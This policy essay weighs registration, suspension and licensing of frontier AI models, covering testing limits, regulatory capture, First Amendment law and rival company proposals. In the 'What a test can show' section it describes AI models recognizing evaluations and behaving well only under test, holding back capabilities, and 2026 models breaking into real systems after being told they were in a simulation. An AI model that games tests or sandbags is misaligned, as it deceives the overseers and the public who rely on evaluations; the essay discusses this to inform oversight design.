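Hadfield, McKernon and their co-authors want a confidential file on each frontier model, with customers required to check it and developers penalized for leaving things out. The conditions set by Guha and colleagues suggest a narrower registry, with clear criteria for who files, an agency with enough staff to check the entries, and officials who know in advance which decisions the information is for. Tracing incidents is the most obvious first use, and it needs little more than a list of developers, model versions and release dates.

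Large developers already accept some reporting. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the big companies and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. That support may not extend to the details, since the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objects to the audits and data-sharing in June's draft federal package.

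Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would test their models, publish reports on new ones and notify the Commerce Department of major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The only registration the law firm describes is for outside evaluators. Registering developers and model versions too would take little extra work, because the companies would already be publishing most of the information.

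Suspension would be much harder to agree on. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only if Commerce persuaded a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Hadfield wants suspension to work quickly. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless Commerce made a new finding of danger. Commerce would have to justify the order at any hearing. Suspending registrations under similar limits would let officials act at once without keeping a developer off the market indefinitely.

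## Should AI developers need a license?

Suspension takes effect after people have started using a model. With a license, officials could act earlier, because the developer would need their permission first. Smith explains the attraction: some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that rules applied only afterward, such as liability, would come too late. The case for licensing depends on five premises:

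1. Severe harm could occur before the market or the courts can respond.
2. Tests can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones.
3. A regulator can judge competently and independently.
4. The government can keep unlicensed models out.
5. The safety gained outweighs the delay and the lost competition.

If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. This standard is a little harsh, since a license that stopped half of the dangerous models might still be worth having.

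### Harm that comes too fast

Lawsuits work well enough for most dangerous products. Someone gets hurt and sues, and the company pays and fixes the fault. This works only if the company can pay for the damage and everyone else can recover from it. Tern, the fictional large developer, is worth $500 billion. If its model caused $10 trillion in damage, Tern could pay for at most 5 percent of it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to guard against the worst cases.

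Governments tend to write safety rules after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that a late response may be useless against a system more intelligent than people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think this reasoning justifies too much. In May 2026, their newsletter's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* described bans on releasing models as an extraordinary use of state power. Such bans respond to harm that has not happened, and they restrict the companies that build a tool instead of the people who misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they want stronger justification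 for it when society could protect itself in less restrictive ways.

In 2023 and 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that laws written in advance might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that Anthropic's Mythos model has since made the danger to computer security undeniable. He is less certain about other dangers, predicting only that biological risks "may soon follow."

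The first premise is therefore best supported for hacking. Delay also clearly helps there, because software companies can repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. For biological weapons and loss of control, supporters of licensing have to base their argument on what models might soon do.

### What a test can show

Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. The regulator would refuse nine dangerous models and license one, but it would also refuse 19 harmless models, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. If the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only three. The other seven would then reach the public with a government license, which might make customers trust them more.

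Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The scheme came to light in 2015 after researchers measured the cars on the road. An AI model might also learn to recognize tests, even if nobody intends it, because test questions can look different from real requests. Officials could test a model on realistic copies of its everyday work, much as the researchers measured cars on the road. They could also study the model's internal workings and inspect its training records for signs that it had learned to please graders.

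A belief that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. The Anthropic models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 had been told they were in a simulation. Officials therefore can't assume that a model will behave in real use as it did in tests, whether its results were good or bad.

Testers also can't look for risks that nobody has thought of. Smith notes that even leading developers have discovered new abilities in their models after release, and expects this to continue. Smith proposes making the license conditional on monitoring and further tests after release. Officials could then grant a license without declaring the model safe, and would keep reviewing their decision.

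Amodei would limit compulsory tests to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A short list gives officials less work and fewer excuses to block a model they dislike, but it leaves out other harms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that a similar list in OpenAI's June plan for a federal law omits privacy, discrimination and fraud. Khan adds that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, both of which are on Amodei's list.

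Tests are better at proving danger than safety. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it has that ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back. The second premise therefore gives more support to letting a regulator reject a model after a bad result than to requiring developers to prove their models safe.

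### Who would judge

The government has few people who could interpret the results of model evaluations. Smith wrote in 2024 that most machine learning experts worked in industry or universities. OpenAI's June plan would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate models before release, but a developer could release a model anyway if the office missed its deadline. Khan points out that the strength of the requirement would depend on the office's ability to keep up.

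Staffing shortages at a licensing agency would be easier to fix than the FDA's troubles with e-cigarette applications might suggest, because there are so few frontier developers. Khan counts roughly five, and thinks government testing could be faster than building a private testing industry from nothing, and more independent. The workload would grow quickly if officials also had to license small developers or every update.

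Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to fix. Reason (2023) warned that large companies can afford to spend heavily on a licensing bureaucracy and can influence its requirements to keep out new rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting Amodei shape the rules because Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

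A rule can be good even if companies support it. In 1902 the large vaccine makers wanted licensing partly to protect their business, but inspectors still drove weak producers from the market. Leaving companies alone hasn't worked well. ARI says that over two years each of the three leading AI developers backed away from or worked around its own safety commitments.

Companies can also influence a regulator in much less obvious ways than lobbying. If an agency keeps revising its standards, each revision gives the company that knows the most about the technology a chance to steer them. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods together with the firms it measures. Khan recommends the ordinary protections of American administrative law, under which an agency must publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its decision. But these steps take time, and Smith thinks speed may be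 the most important quality for an AI regulator. Mark and Scher also worry that normal rulemaking may be too slow.

Officials could also use the power to refuse a license to punish a company. AI as Normal Technology cites the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a sign of where licensing could lead. Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four named risks and adding protections against favoritism. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require the government to go to court to stop a company from developing or using a dangerous system. A judge would be slower than an agency but much harder for a president to pressure. Congress could combine agency and court review by letting officials impose a short emergency stop that expires unless a judge extends it.

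### Models that nobody licensed

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued against licensing in June 2023. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* begins with the problem of enforcement, since people who intend harm will not apply for a license. Governments could ask data centers to report customers who use a lot of computing, but as training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor more and more people. The cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

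Their other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 chips for 60 days. At the hourly prices Narayanan and Kapoor quoted, renting those chips would have cost about $800,000 to $2.3 million, and they assumed a bulk discount would bring the cost below $1 million. They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would gain a few years at most.

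They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. The licensed companies would also have more say over what chatbots may discuss, and could dismiss outside critics as uninformed.

Both objections can apply to a badly enforced license, even though a license that anyone can ignore seems unlikely to do much to protect the licensed companies. For example, honest e-cigarette companies paid for FDA applications while unauthorized products took most of the sales.

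By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had shortened their estimate of the gap between the best models and those available to everyone to a few months at most, partly because of open-weight releases. If Tern finished a model in January and officials refused to license it, people might be able to download an equally capable model by June. The refusal's effect would last longer if rivals had been planning to distill Tern's model, since they couldn't train on its answers if it was never released.

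A five-month gap is long enough to repair many software flaws, but not to prepare every hospital for an engineered virus. Amodei wants to widen it by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access to data centers from China, and acting against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A license could still control most ordinary business. China already makes companies file the open-weight models they host for the public, and an American law could do the same. Such a law would have little effect on a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home. Licensing therefore offers more protection against accidents at the leading companies than against deliberate misuse. New dangers probably appear at those companies first. Partly for that reason, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private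 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would concentrate oversight there, although Ball opposes a central regulator.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, to become central to AI policy. They fault people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, but accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. This leaves room for a short delay at the frontier if governments use the time to strengthen defenses.

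### Delay and barriers to entry

American companies introduced far fewer new drugs after the 1962 drug law, although economists dispute how much of the decline the law caused. A slow AI license could likewise keep useful models from hospitals and researchers. It would also help countries without such a rule catch up, which is President Trump's usual argument for lighter regulation.

The burden would fall hardest on newcomers. If an application cost $20 million, Tern would spend 0.1 percent of its yearly revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 4 percent. Khan describes such requirements as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier.

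The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects and opposed licenses for projects well below that level. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

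Those rules would cover Tern and leave the start-up Pell free to compete. But they would also exempt Oriel, the fictional open-weight developer, which trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations but earns only $300 million a year and spends $600 million. Anyone could then download a model that Tern would have had to submit for testing. A threshold high enough to protect competition can therefore weaken the fourth premise, while lowering it enough to cover Oriel would burden more newcomers. Congress could reduce this conflict by paying to test smaller developers' models that exceed the compute threshold.

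### Is a license to release a model a restraint on speech?

In the United States, a developer might also argue that requiring a license violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning government bans on speech before it takes place.

The leading cases involve the press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that officials had used to shut down a newspaper. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), it refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Lawyers take from that case the standard that the harm must be "direct, immediate, and irreparable." The main exception is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case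 after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. A government that blocked Tern's model could likewise have reason to drop its case once an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

These cases apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of State*, about a researcher who needed a license under export rules to publish an encryption program. The district court ruled in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. An appeals court was also sympathetic in 1999, but its reasoning covered only source code, which people can read, and not object code, which only instructs a machine. The decision does not bind other courts.

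Mark and Scher argue that model weights resemble object code, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. The training methods that engineers write and debate are more likely to be protected as speech. A model's answers are also more likely to be protected, since a person may use a chatbot to express an idea and readers have a right to receive it.

Other courts have accepted that code can express ideas but still let the government regulate what it does. Two examples are *Junger v. Daley* (2000), on encryption, and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), on software that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. In *Vartuli*, an appeals court upheld a rule that made the seller of a trading program register with the federal commodities regulator. Requiring AI developers to register would probably be easier to defend than requiring them to get a license.

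Even if releasing a model is speech, a license could survive a First Amendment challenge. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before theaters could show them. Mark and Scher draw on that decision and later ones to derive four requirements for licensing speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Federal officials completed a framework for reviewing models in August 2026 but did not publish it, so it would fail the first requirement if it became compulsory.

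The fourth requirement would make officials prove that a model was dangerous, as the FDA must when it suspends a food facility. In drug approval, the company usually has to prove its product safe. Courts might not require officials to carry this burden for every license. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licenses for adult businesses, the lead opinion did not place it on the city, partly because officials weren't judging particular films. A license for the developer may therefore be easier to defend than a license for each model.

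Courts are more lenient toward rules that ignore what the speech is about, so the type of test matters too. Checking whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon means judging the content of its answers, so a court might apply its strictest standard, which requires a narrow rule that serves a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that those organizations were about to attack. But they expect some courts to find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract to justify the same treatment.

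### What the companies proposed on November 30

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published competing plans on the same day in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants Congress to slow it down. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models and could block them. He compares the proposed 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Companies also could not train or deploy more capable models unless their safety measures had improved to match.

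This is effectively a licensing system, and it would cover more than release. Anthropic has voluntarily begun doing some of this, but its experimental waiting period is only 14 days.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

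The plan would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower scores being better. To calculate it, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens, reverse the sign and take the exponential. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

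Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a week earlier. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he has conceded that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from teaching models to reason step by step. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI calculates its figures using internal code that outsiders can't see, and that the plan doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

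The two plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei's would legally bind every covered company, whereas OpenAI's depends on rivals keeping a promise. OpenAI's June plan gave the government a larger role, but not the power to block.

Neither plan satisfied everyone. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's ideas. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors a superintelligence ban with Senator Sanders, wrote in a post reproduced by Common Dreams that slowing down was not enough.

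### Alternatives to a license

Supporters of liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Officials wouldn't have to know the right precautions in advance, and a small company like Pell would face the same threat as Tern. Amodei and ARI both want liability to continue alongside safety rules, so that passing the government's tests would not protect a company from lawsuits. But victims may struggle to prove which model hurt them, and they can't recover more than the company owns.

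Mandatory audits would give the government information without giving it a veto. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that outside audits and incident reports would let officials learn about risks and check companies' statements without a huge increase in staff. It also warns that a new agency for all of AI would overlap with existing regulators. The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. Under OpenAI's June plan, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, but Khan points out that they wouldn't check whether its public reports were complete or its redactions fair. Khan would require the company to file unredacted copies of those reports with a regulator.

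Ball, who now works at OpenAI, proposes private governance. The government would authorize several private bodies to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, but would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking compliance, and the government would oversee them to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers. Ball does not expect any system to control all AI development and aims for "a modicum of order."

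The offer would attract only developers who fear lawsuits. Tern would gain little by joining if courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse. If courts often did, the protection would be valuable, but victims would lose a route to compensation. ARI's position on liability would rule out such an exchange.

An open-weight developer like Oriel has the most to gain from protection from liability for misuse, since it can't stop people from misusing a model they have downloaded. But a certifier might require it to watch for illegal requests, and Ball acknowledges that developers of open models often can't do that. The certifier would then have to exclude Oriel or excuse it from one of the main safeguards it required of Tern.
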